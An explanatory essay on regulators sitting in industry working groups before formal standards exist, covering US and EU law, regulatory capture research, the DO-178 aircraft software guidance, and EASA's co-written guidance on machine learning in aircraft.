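# Regulators in industry working groups before formal AI standards exist

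## What it means for a regulator to sit in an industry working group

In technical regulation, a working group is a committee that drafts guidance or standards for a product. Most members are usually company engineers. Government officials often join them, often before any formal standard for the technology exists and before the regulator has published a draft rule for public comment (the pre-proposal stage). An official who takes part while the group is still writing is an embedded regulator. The practice is old and fairly ordinary. Regulators have worked this way with manufacturers on aircraft software, diesel emissions tests and medical devices, and government institutes that test AI models now work in a similar way with the companies that train them.

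Many working groups meet inside a standards body, such as RTCA for aviation or SAE for vehicles, which publishes agreed technical documents. A document becomes a consensus standard when the body adopts it after balloting its members and resolving their objections. Guidance describes how to meet a requirement and is not binding when published, though it may become so later.

Some people think regulators should learn from the companies that build AI systems, because they cannot write sensible rules for technology they do not understand. Others think companies that help write their own rules will write them to suit themselves, but both views can be true of the same meeting.

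### Observer, voting member, co-author

An official can take one of three roles in a working group. The first is observer. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 1031.10* (2006), which governs the staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, observation means attending a meeting "for the purpose of observing and gathering information". An observer learns which options the engineers considered and why they dropped some of them, which finished documents rarely record. The observer cannot vote and is not responsible for the wording, though a committee is unlikely to ignore disapproval from an official whose agency will later judge its members' products.

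A voting member argues, proposes changes and casts a ballot. Commission staff need authorisation to do this or to take a leadership position in the group. Voting gives the regulator a formal way to object, since a standards body has to resolve objections before it adopts a text. The vote is also recorded, so an agency whose official voted yes will find it awkward to reject the standard a year later, even if it attached a disclaimer to the vote.

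A regulator is a co-author when its official drafts passages, when the agency and a company publish a text together, or when the agency joins a committee expecting to propose whatever the committee agrees on. Co-authorship gives the regulator the most control over the wording but leaves it least able to assess the text independently, because an official who wrote a clause is badly placed to judge months later whether it is strict enough.

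### The legal basis

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, US federal agencies must generally use consensus standards instead of their own, and must work with the bodies that write them. Circular A-119, an instruction to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, makes participation mandatory when it serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission, legal authority, priorities and budget (OMB, 2016). Officials may vote at every stage and may chair the committee, unless the law or their own agency forbids it. Their presence "does not connote agency endorsement" of what the body decides, and the agency keeps its power to set the acceptable level of risk.

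An OMB provision that matters a good deal for young technologies directs agencies not to write their own standard when a consensus body is already working on a suitable one and will probably finish in time. The agency should instead join the committee, or at least follow its work.

The safeguards are worded less strictly than the duty. Agencies "should" tell the public when they join a standards project that may feed into an important rule, and officials should avoid undue influence and the appearance of it. In a 2014 draft of the revision, OMB defined an open process as one that gives people meaningful opportunities to take part "at all stages". Many commenters complained about the burden, and OMB dropped the phrase. It would have most helped outsiders who want to see a text while it is still easy to change.

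The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds its staff to tighter conditions. Under the FDA's *21 CFR 10.95* (2011), a private group must ask in writing for an FDA employee to take part officially. In its reply, the agency states whether the employee will vote, repeats that participation is not an endorsement, and bars the employee from later serving as the "deciding official" on that standard. Both letters go into a public file. The group must let any interested person submit views without paying a fee, and it must not design the standard for the economic benefit of any company. The FDA bases its internal standards programme on the 1995 act, the Circular and this rule.

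The bar, however, only keeps the employee from signing the ruling as the deciding official. Colleagues may sign it, and the rule doesn't stop the employee from advising them. The Commissioner can also waive both the disclaimer and the bar in writing when direct FDA involvement serves the public interest. One listed example is drafting uniform laws and regulations, so the waiver can cover co-authorship, where the reasons for keeping writer and judge apart are strongest.

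Standards under the EU AI Act follow the process in Regulation 1025/2012. The European Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard in support of a law. Committees made up largely of company experts draft it. The Commission then checks the result against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Member states should encourage public authorities to take part in the drafting where appropriate. The standards bodies must help small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social organisations to take part, and the EU funds some of those organisations. The Commission has the most influence when it words the request and when it decides whether to publish the reference.

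### How a committee's text comes to bind people

A working group cannot make law. Its text gains legal weight later, when somebody with power uses it, which can happen in four main ways.

A regulator can accept the text as a means of compliance. The law sets a goal, and the regulator announces that following a particular document is one way to show that a product meets it, as aviation authorities do with DO-178, RTCA's guidance on aircraft software. Companies are still allowed to use other methods, but few have a reason to try, because they would have to persuade the regulator that the method is adequate, which takes time and may fail.

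An agency goes further when it incorporates a standard into a regulation by reference. The cited edition then becomes law, even though a private committee wrote it and a private body may own the copyright. Public-interest groups and others have argued that people should be able to read such law free of charge. OMB left it to the Office of the Federal Register to decide what makes a standard "reasonably available", and since 2014 that office has required agencies to summarise the standard and explain where to find it. When the committee publishes a new edition, the old one stays in force until the agency amends its rule. OMB asks agencies to check every such reference every three to five years.

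The EU equivalent is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has published the reference to a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but if they do, an authority that thinks their product is unsafe has to overcome the presumption.

The last route is through the courts. In an American negligence case, a defendant can cite compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a plaintiff can cite the defendant's failure to follow it, though neither is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. Hand reasoned that an entire industry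 may lag behind what care requires. Still, a document that an industry and its regulator wrote together is better evidence than custom alone, and it can serve as evidence even if no agency ever adopts it.

### The case for joining early

The expertise argument for embedded regulators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies hold knowledge that the regulator needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.
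2. Advice is cheapest to act on before the regulator has published a draft.
3. A text that companies and regulators from several countries write together can serve in all of those countries.
4. So the regulator should be in the room while the first text is taking shape.

There is good evidence that companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) reprints an interview in which an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained why the agency asks industry for help so early. Without that help, the official said, staff would consult textbooks and write ridiculous rules, because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". But state regulators also gave EPA useful material, including permits and the conditions they had imposed on factories. If a technology already has customers, inspectors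 or independent laboratories, more of the knowledge may be available outside the companies than they suggest.

American regulators can accept advice more easily before they publish a proposal, partly because of procedure. An agency that changes its published proposal too much has to publish a new one and invite comments again, but before publication it can change anything. This also makes it easier for companies to influence the regulation early, so industry lawyers advise clients to get involved before the proposal. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, complete with technical data, and handing it to EPA before the agency had really started. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said.

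Trade law supports the third premise. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to play a full part, as far as their resources allow, in preparing international standards for products that they regulate or expect to regulate. US agencies also may not create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce. With a shared standard, manufacturers don't have to build a different product for each market. But any weakness in the standard affects every market at once, and correcting it requires agreement across all of them.

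If all three premises hold, they show that a regulator should listen early, which it can do as an observer. Giving the regulator a vote requires a further argument, perhaps that a public official balances a committee full of company staff, and OMB does describe participation as contributing to balance. Co-authorship also requires some reason to believe that the agency can later judge its own text impartially. In its rule on deciding officials, the FDA acknowledges that individuals often cannot judge their own work this way.

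### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler started the modern theory of regulatory capture with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. They want what only a state can give them, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and control over prices. This happens mostly because a firm has more at stake than any one customer. A rule that moves a million dollars from a million customers to one firm costs each customer a dollar, too little to justify writing a letter, while the firm will spend much of the million to get the rule. Stigler looked for this pattern in state weight limits on trucks and in the licensing of occupations.

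Capture theory has held up well as an account of who tends to win, but it is a poor way to judge a particular rule. Anyone who expects capture can find it wherever companies are pleased, and companies are sometimes pleased with good rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They then have to show that policy shifted from there toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

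By this definition, a regulator who makes a mistake on their own is not captured, nor is one whom companies lobby without success. A rule that benefits both industry and the public does not count as capture either. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Most plausible complaints about working groups concern weak capture.

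Industry can capture a regulator without bribes or job offers. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that the agency struggles to process it and groups with small budgets give up. American law makes this worse because an agency risks losing in court if it leaves a serious comment unanswered, so it has to deal with everything that arrives. James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's volume, described cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their status, or belong to the same social and professional networks.

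Overload and cultural capture need different remedies. More staff, page limits or independent technical help would relieve overload. Those measures would do little about an official who has come to see the product as its designers do, but rotating staff or seating people with other backgrounds might help. Cultural capture also fits the Carpenter and Moss test less well, because two groups of engineers can grow alike after years on the same committee without anyone intending it. A long-serving embedded regulator is probably more exposed to cultural capture than to overload, since one reason to sit in the group is to keep up with the technical material.

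### Ninety air-pollution rules

Few studies have counted who talks to regulators before they propose a rule. Wagner and colleagues did so for ninety rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009, each limiting toxic air pollution from a different kind of industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. They chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting the cruder forms of capture. Law students coded the index of each rule's public file, noting who had contacted the agency, how and when. They also coded EPA's account of the significant comments on each proposal and what the agency did about them.

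Across ninety rules, EPA averaged 84 informal contacts with industry per rule before publishing a proposal, plus 86 written exchanges that followed formal requests for information. It averaged nine contacts with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Wagner and colleagues put the ratio of industry to public-interest contacts at 170 to one or higher, though their averages for informal contacts give about 120 to one. The stage before the proposal lasted almost four years on average, more than twice as long as the stage from proposal to final rule.

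After EPA published a proposed rule, industry sent about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups sent about 4%. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. EPA made about thirteen significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule in some way. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (correlation 0.56).

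The data cannot show that early access produced weak rules. The 83% figure covers changes made after the proposal, and for the earlier period the researchers had no first draft to compare with the published one. If anything, industry's long list of requests at the comment stage suggests that it had not got everything it wanted beforehand. The researchers mostly report the other weaknesses themselves. EPA did not have to log early contacts, so the files are incomplete. The coding could not distinguish large changes from small ones, and the researchers assumed that weakening changes came from industry and strengthening ones from public-interest groups. Agreement between coders fell as low as 0.36 on one measure, against a usual benchmark of 0.75.

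Wagner and colleagues also respond to three explanations that would make the imbalance less worrying. The first is that EPA expects pressure and starts with an extra-strict draft. They doubt this, because courts review each objection separately and give an agency no credit for having met industry halfway overall. The second is that the statute dictates the outcome and leaves little to win. In that case, they reply, industry was wasting a great deal of money. The third is that politicians push back on the public's behalf, but the files contain only 46 communications from Congress for all ninety rules. Their best evidence of harm comes from the courts, where six of the rules went to a final judgment. Environmental groups won five of those cases, some with opinions that rebuked EPA for failing to protect public health as the statute required. This comes close to the benchmark that Carpenter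 and Moss ask for, although six disputed rules are not a fair sample of the ninety.

EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public-interest groups brought nearly all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. The groups had little money and spent it on making sure that a rule would exist, leaving its contents largely to others. Murphy (2014) adds that when policymaking moves to the period before public notice, these groups also lack the information they need to have any influence.

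It is uncertain how far this applies to other fields. Air-toxics rules look like an extreme case. An earlier study of forty rules at four agencies, which Wagner and colleagues cite for comparison, found that businesses sent about 57% of the comments. Phoning an agency also differs from sitting on a committee with its staff, although the official who worried about ridiculous rules mentioned joint industry-agency workgroups as one of EPA's methods.

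### Thirty-five negotiated rules

In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed by statute in 1990, an agency writes a proposed rule jointly with outside groups. It sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on the text, normally by unanimity. If it succeeds, the agency typically publishes the agreed text as its proposal, and the usual comment period follows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, advocates believe the method can speed up rules, reduce litigation and produce more creative solutions.

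In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) examined whether negotiated rulemaking saved time and reduced lawsuits, as promised. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 were finished, 19 were pending and 13 had been abandoned. The 35 finished rules made up 0.07% of all final rules since 1983 and took 835 days on average. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years.

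Whether that is fast depends on the comparison. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong found that negotiation saved EPA eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules. Coglianese used the same benchmark for all twelve negotiated rules that EPA had finished, then added the three still pending as if EPA had completed them at the end of 1996.

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
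|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 150 more substantial rules | 1,108 | 872 |
| Four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 778 | 868 |
| All twelve finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those twelve plus three pending | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The time saved shrinks to about three months, and even that may be an artefact of the starting dates. Coglianese counted from the public notice of negotiation, whereas the benchmark used internal files, which put the start more than four months earlier for the four earlier rules. Participants also had to put in far more concentrated effort than an ordinary rule requires.

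The results on lawsuits were worse for advocates of negotiated rulemaking. Challengers took six of EPA's twelve negotiated rules to court, which Coglianese reports is a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. The rule on cleaner-burning gasoline shows that an agreement may not prevent lawsuits. Oil, car and renewable-fuel companies and environmentalists reached a deal that one trade report described as nearly litigation-proof. The American Petroleum Institute and Texaco filed challenges within ten days of the final rule. A trade association of tank-truck operators, which had no representative on the committee, sued over liability that the rule placed on its members. Venezuela and Brazil then won a case against the rule at the World Trade Organization.

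Philip Harter, widely regarded as the main architect of the 1990 act, called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". Harter objected that counting from official notices makes negotiation look slow, since some agencies had published proposals long before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese replied that the count began only when an agency announced its plan to negotiate. Harter also pointed out that new legislation had delayed one of the twelve rules. Coglianese agreed but answered that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. Harter later argued that negotiation produces better rules, but Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, found no credible evidence for this.

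Coglianese has the stronger argument about time, but twelve rules is a small number, and two or three fewer lawsuits would have changed the results. Participants' satisfaction does not settle much either. In preliminary results from a separate interview study, 85% of participants in negotiated rulemakings and 76% of those in ordinary ones thought the benefits of taking part at least matched the costs, but the difference was not statistically significant. A narrower finding seems solid. Even with public meetings and citizen groups taking part, joint drafting did not reliably save time, and people left out of the committee later sued. Working groups that meet in private with fewer kinds of members cannot assume they will do better.

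### Four questions for each case

Judging embedded regulators requires following a single text from a committee's first draft to its effects in the world, which neither study did. Four questions make it possible to do this for one technology at a time and to compare the answers across technologies.

1. Who wrote the first text? The answer should name the drafters' employers and the seat that the official held. One industry lawyer quoted by Wagner and colleagues advised handing the agency draft language, since whatever it fails to remove still reflects the client's thinking.
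2. How much of that text survived into the rule? "Rule" here includes an accepted means of compliance or a cited standard. Where early drafts are public, this fills the gap that Wagner and colleagues had to leave open.
3. What did outsiders ask for and not get? Outsiders include consumer, patient, worker and civil-society representatives, and sometimes smaller companies. A refusal is evidence of capture only if the request would have served the public and the industry worked to defeat it.
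4. What happened to safety or speed? Accident rates, emissions on the road and the months it took to reach a usable rule all count. A text that companies wrote almost alone may still have saved lives, and one with every interest at the table may have arrived too late to matter.

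## Aircraft software: how committee guidance became the accepted route to approval

Airliners began to carry flight software in the 1970s, and by the end of that decade regulators still had no agreed way to judge whether it was safe. Watrous, president of RTCA at the time of writing, recalled in *Perspectives* (2005) that they needed guidance the industry would accept. In May 1980 RTCA set up Special Committee 145 to write guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could use. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, had a similar text ready to publish that October, but held it back and joined the Americans. RTCA published the joint result, DO-178, in January 1982.

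Later committees revised DO-178 three times. After each version, the FAA issued an advisory circular, which describes a means of compliance the agency will accept.

| Version | Published | Committee | FAA circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | January 1982 | SC-145 | AC 20-115 (1982) |
| DO-178A | 1985 | SC-152 | AC 20-115A (1986) |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | SC-167 | AC 20-115B (1993) |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | SC-205 | AC 20-115C (2013), AC 20-115D (2017) |

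The FAA's early circulars did little more than draw attention to the then-current version of DO-178, according to Wikipedia's *AC 20-115*. They did not change the committee's text. The FAA recognised DO-178B within six weeks of its publication.

The FAA could move that fast because its own staff had helped write the document. It had formally asked for the revision in 1989, and the membership list in RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (DO-178B, 1992) includes about two dozen FAA staff. No single company had as many, though company engineers far outnumbered officials overall. A Boeing engineer chaired the American committee, with an FAA official as secretary. A UK regulator chaired the European side, with a secretary from the manufacturer Aerospatiale. FAA staff also sat on the editorial group, so they co-wrote the text as well as voting on it.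 The closest to public-interest participants were the pilots' association and a handful of academics.

### From a failure to a list of objectives

DO-178B was a complete rewrite that introduced the five software levels still in use. Suppose a manufacturer is designing a fly-by-wire airliner, in which a computer reads the pilot's controls and moves the elevators, with no mechanical link between the two. Engineers first list the ways this function could fail. The software might stop working, or it might move the elevators without a command, which is often worse.

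They then rate the consequences. An uncommanded dive could destroy the aircraft, which makes the failure catastrophic. The FAA's proposed rule *System Safety Assessments* (2022) defines a catastrophic failure as one that "would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

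Rushby explained the rough calculation behind that number in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are a hundred ways to lose an aircraft. For none of these failures to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

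The severity rating fixes the software level, and the level fixes how many of DO-178B's objectives the developer has to meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | No figure | D | 28 |
| None | No figure | E | 0 |

The elevator software is Level A, so all 66 objectives apply. The developer must write plans, trace each requirement through to code and tests, control every change, and have people outside the development team carry out some of the checks. Level A adds one objective to those for Level B, a demanding test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If the code moves the elevator only when the autopilot is off and a sensor reading is valid, testers must show that each condition can change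 the outcome by itself. They need one test with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. They must also derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code.

### Why companies rarely choose another method

The FAA calls its current circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), "not mandatory", but a company that uses it must follow it "in all applicable respects". In practice, DO-178B was the "primary means" of getting airliner software approved for about two decades, according to NASA researcher Holloway in *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

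*AMC 20-115D* (2017), the matching document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets conditions for using a different method. The method must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it product by product. A company could therefore spend years persuading EASA to accept its method, then have to make the case again for its next product.

Equivalence is also hard to prove because DO-178B gives few reasons for its objectives. Rushby's example is MC/DC, whose obvious purpose is thorough testing. Developers can pass it only if their requirements are nearly as detailed as the code, and the tests also expose code that can never run. A substitute that tested just as thoroughly could miss both benefits without breaking a written rule.

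The 2017 circular also accommodates the investment that companies have already made. A developer with sound DO-178B processes may keep using them on new projects if it meets certain conditions, while a newcomer should start with DO-178C. Manufacturers can even reuse software approved under the 1982 text if its service history and level are acceptable. This is sensible engineering, since proven software is often safer than new software, and it also suits established suppliers.

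### What regulators wrote on their own

Regulators also had a private forum, the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), where officials from several countries could settle their differences without manufacturers present. The group first met in November 1990 to give consistent comments on the draft of DO-178B, according to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*.

After 1992 CAST wrote position papers on points that developers and officials interpreted differently. CAST-10, for instance, addressed what counts as a "decision" when testers measure coverage. According to Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, it could be any true-or-false expression, or only one where the program branches. The choice affects how many tests a developer must run. The papers were formally neither policy nor guidance.

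When RTCA and EUROCAE planned DO-178C, one goal was to bring this material into a text that everyone had agreed on. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) traces what happened to it. CAST-12, a regulators' paper, dealt with compilers, which turn source code into machine code and sometimes add instructions that match nothing the programmer wrote. DO-178B required Level A developers to check such additions, but the requirement was missing from the tables of objectives and was often misunderstood. The new joint committee made it a numbered objective and went further than the regulators had alone by extending it from compilers to every tool that helps generate the final code. The committee also added a more flexible form of MC/DC that authorities had already been accepting in practice.

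CAST has been inactive since October 2016. The FAA says this is because regulators now harmonise partly through "direct collaboration with industry on technical topics". This probably avoids some duplicated work, but regulators lost a place to agree on a position before negotiating with industry.

### The argument over DO-178C

SC-205 began meeting in March 2005. According to Pothon, its planners thought DO-178B struck about the right balance between effort and confidence, so the aim was to modernise it "without raising the bar". One of the committee's instructions was to consider the economic impact of changes, though "without compromising system safety".

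DO-178 is mainly a process standard, under which a developer shows that it carried out the right activities. Early on, the committee considered going well beyond modernising the standard by requiring safety cases, in which the developer argues explicitly from evidence that its particular system is safe. A safety case can fit an unusual design better and may expose a gap that a general checklist misses, but it depends on the quality of one company's reasoning. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

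The committee kept the process standard and decided to make certification neither harder nor easier, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*. That decision suited companies whose DO-178B processes already worked, but it would be poor evidence of regulatory capture because the safety record at the time gave no clear reason for stricter requirements.

A more modest request was that the committee write down the rationale for every objective early on, which would have helped settle other debates. The committee finished the rationale too late for that and put it in a companion document. In September 2012 the FAA and NASA started a project to reconstruct the argument underlying DO-178C. In a first pass, Holloway judged that only 21 of the standard's 71 Level A objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct, while another 36 give grounds for confidence in that conclusion and 14 supply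 context.

Tom Ferrell, a consultant who had helped draft SC-205's terms of reference, made the sharpest public complaint, calling the committee "fundamentally broken" in *Perspectives* (2008). Ground systems such as air traffic control had their own software guidance, DO-278, and SC-205's full membership had voted repeatedly to merge it with DO-178. RTCA's programme management committee overruled the members at the urging of SC-205's chair. By Ferrell's account, the FAA's voting members argued that suppliers of ground systems were less mature and might not meet the stricter airborne objectives. Ferrell answered that less mature suppliers need stricter rules, and attributed the decision to politics and economics.

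Pothon's milder explanation is that some industry representatives worried about side effects on projects already using DO-278. Either way, the merger had a plausible safety benefit but lost partly because it would have inconvenienced companies, and FAA officials sided with them. This looks more like capture than the safety-case decision does. But most of the people who voted for the merger probably worked in industry too, and nobody has shown that keeping two documents made flying less safe. The committee later revised DO-278, largely to keep it consistent with DO-178C.

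Ferrell also feared that the new documents might be unusable. That seems to have been wrong, at least for the core text. In the Aviation Today article *DO-178C*, Cyrille Comar, a member of SC-205, described that text as very similar to DO-178B. RTCA did deliver late, however, publishing DO-178C in December 2011 instead of 2008 as planned, and the FAA did not recognise it until July 2013.

### Does it work?

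Rushby reported that, as of 2011, investigators had not blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service. Software had also prevented many accidents. Improved ground-proximity warnings had nearly eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into terrain, which had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

Rushby concluded that DO-178B seemed to work, but that nobody knew exactly how well, or why. One difficulty is that the tolerable failure rates are probabilities, while the objectives are about correctness. It isn't obvious why doing more checks should turn a rate of 10⁻⁷ into 10⁻⁹. Rushby's way of connecting them is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs:

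P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect treats imperfect software as certain to fail, so it relies entirely on DO-178B to make imperfection unlikely. If Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, the chance that it is imperfect must then also be about one in a billion. Rushby did not believe this. Software had contributed to several incidents and to one accident with serious injuries, on aircraft that had flown far less than a billion hours, so the true failure rate might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft very heavily, which could plausibly bring the chance that imperfect software fails below 10⁻³. On those rough numbers, DO-178B may reduce the chance of imperfection to only about one in 10,000, with testing accounting for the remaining reduction in the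 failure rate.

The good safety record of aircraft software has possible explanations other than DO-178. Aircraft change slowly, investigators study every accident, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. Nearly all airliner software goes through DO-178, so there is no control group. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the companies do much of the oversight. They know the systems better than an outsider would, but they are checking their own employer. Rushby worried that outsourcing was eroding these informal protections.

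Rushby also found that essentially all the known failures came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. Later events fit that finding painfully well. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The code did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as major, not catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would react correctly. DO-178 offers little protection against a mistake like that, because developers take the severity rating as their starting point. (The reliance on written requirements also leaves a gap for machine learning.)

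### The Arsenal draft

The severity ratings come from a separate FAA regulation on system safety, section 25.1309, and updating it went much more slowly. In 1996 the FAA gave the job to a working group under its rulemaking advisory committee. The group recommended a new rule and a draft circular, AC 25.1309-1B, which engineers know by its 2002 "Arsenal" version. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in October 2003. The FAA did so only in August 2024, according to its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

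Part of the delay came from the working groups. Several had made inconsistent recommendations about latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices until something else breaks. The FAA set up another group in 2006 to reconcile the recommendations. That group reported in 2010, and the FAA published a proposal twelve years later.

Latent failures were a known danger throughout this period. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with a contaminated valve that had gone undetected. The valve and a subsequent short circuit together caused a thrust reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died. Until the 2024 rule, FAA regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure combined with one other failure could be catastrophic.

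Meanwhile, manufacturers were already using the draft. The FAA allowed this project by project, through findings that the draft gave an equivalent level of safety. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged the FAA to make safety assessments as conservative as the group's draft guidance intended. When the FAA proposed its own rule, almost every organisation that commented wanted it closer to the European version, so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two standards, and the FAA moved it closer. By then the FAA had less freedom to choose different wording, because Europe had already turned the working groups' recommendations into regulation.

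## Machine learning in aircraft: guidance co-written by a regulator and a start-up

DO-178 depends on tracing written requirements into code, but a neural network has no lines of code that match a requirement. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers can say what the network should do, but they can't point to the weights that do it. Test coverage also stops being useful. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

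Two groups started looking for a substitute in 2019. One was a large committee of the kind that wrote DO-178, run jointly by SAE and EUROCAE. The other consisted of EASA staff and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing an autopilot meant to fly without a pilot. They worked under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which EASA uses to study a new technology with a company. The smaller group produced its first report within ten months, and EASA based its guidance, and later a draft rule, partly on the results.

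### The W-shaped process

The first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its main result was a process for developing machine learning systems, which EASA predicted would be a "key enabler" for approving them. The worked example was a Daedalean product that guides a landing aircraft by finding the runway in camera images.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. The new process joins two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained network that works on the developer's computers, and the second ends with that network working on the aircraft's computer. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report of the second joint project, list the steps. For a landing system they would go roughly like this:

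1. **Requirements management.** The team uses the ordinary aviation process to state what the system must do, including the runways, distances and weather it has to handle.
2. **Data management.** Engineers collect images that match those conditions, mark the runway in each, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team decides how to measure accuracy, which network designs to try and how to choose between them.
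4. **Model training.** Engineers train several networks, compare them on the validation images and pick one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen network on the test images, which played no part in training or selection. This shows how well its accuracy carries over to new images and where it misses the runway. The failures go to the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits.
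7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check speed and memory use, as with any software, and confirm that the conversion has not cost too much accuracy. ("Inference" means running a finished model.)
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A separate check confirms that the images really covered the required conditions and that the team used each set properly.
9. **Requirements verification.** The ordinary process resumes, with tests of the whole system against its requirements.

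If engineers keep testing new networks on the same separate set of images, they will eventually find one that does well on those images by luck. Cima and colleagues called the first report's wording on this point "somewhat misleading" and corrected it.

Their own project, from July 2020 to May 2021, focused on installing the network on the aircraft without losing accuracy. It used another Daedalean product, a camera system that spots nearby aircraft. It also examined how to explain a network's outputs and limit the harm from its mistakes. For example, a monitor can warn that a scene is unlike anything in the training data, and a tracking filter can combine several images so that one bad reading has little effect.

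Even a perfect test result gives limited confidence in a network. A network with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding the runway in all of *n* independent test images. To be 99% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the team needs enough images to push that chance under 1%, which takes about 4.6/*p* images. That means 4,600 images for an error rate of one in a thousand, 460,000 for one in 100,000, and 4.6 billion for one in a billion. Errors per image are not the same as failures per flight hour, and filtering can stop many errors from causing failures. But successive video frames are far from independent, and the calculation holds only if real flights resemble the test images. These limits are a large part of why nobody yet knows how to approve a neural network for the most critical functions.

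### From the reports to a draft rule

After the first report, EASA said it would "generalise, abstract, and complement" the findings to produce guidance. It opened a draft for consultation in April 2021, while the second project with Daedalean was still running. Cima and colleagues say the project and the drafting helped each other, because the discussions brought product developers' experience into EASA's text.

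In December 2021 EASA published the result, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, as Issue 01 of its AI concept paper. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person who makes and carries out every decision. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and added Level 2, where the system can choose and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it.

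EASA kept the W-shaped process almost unchanged. It renamed two of the steps, and the second joint report adopted the new names. EASA's guidance also covers much that the first report had not focused on, including an ethics assessment and long chapters on how people work with AI. Daedalean's landing system is the first worked example in Issue 02 and takes up about fourteen pages. A Boeing system for automatic taxiing comes later in the same chapter.

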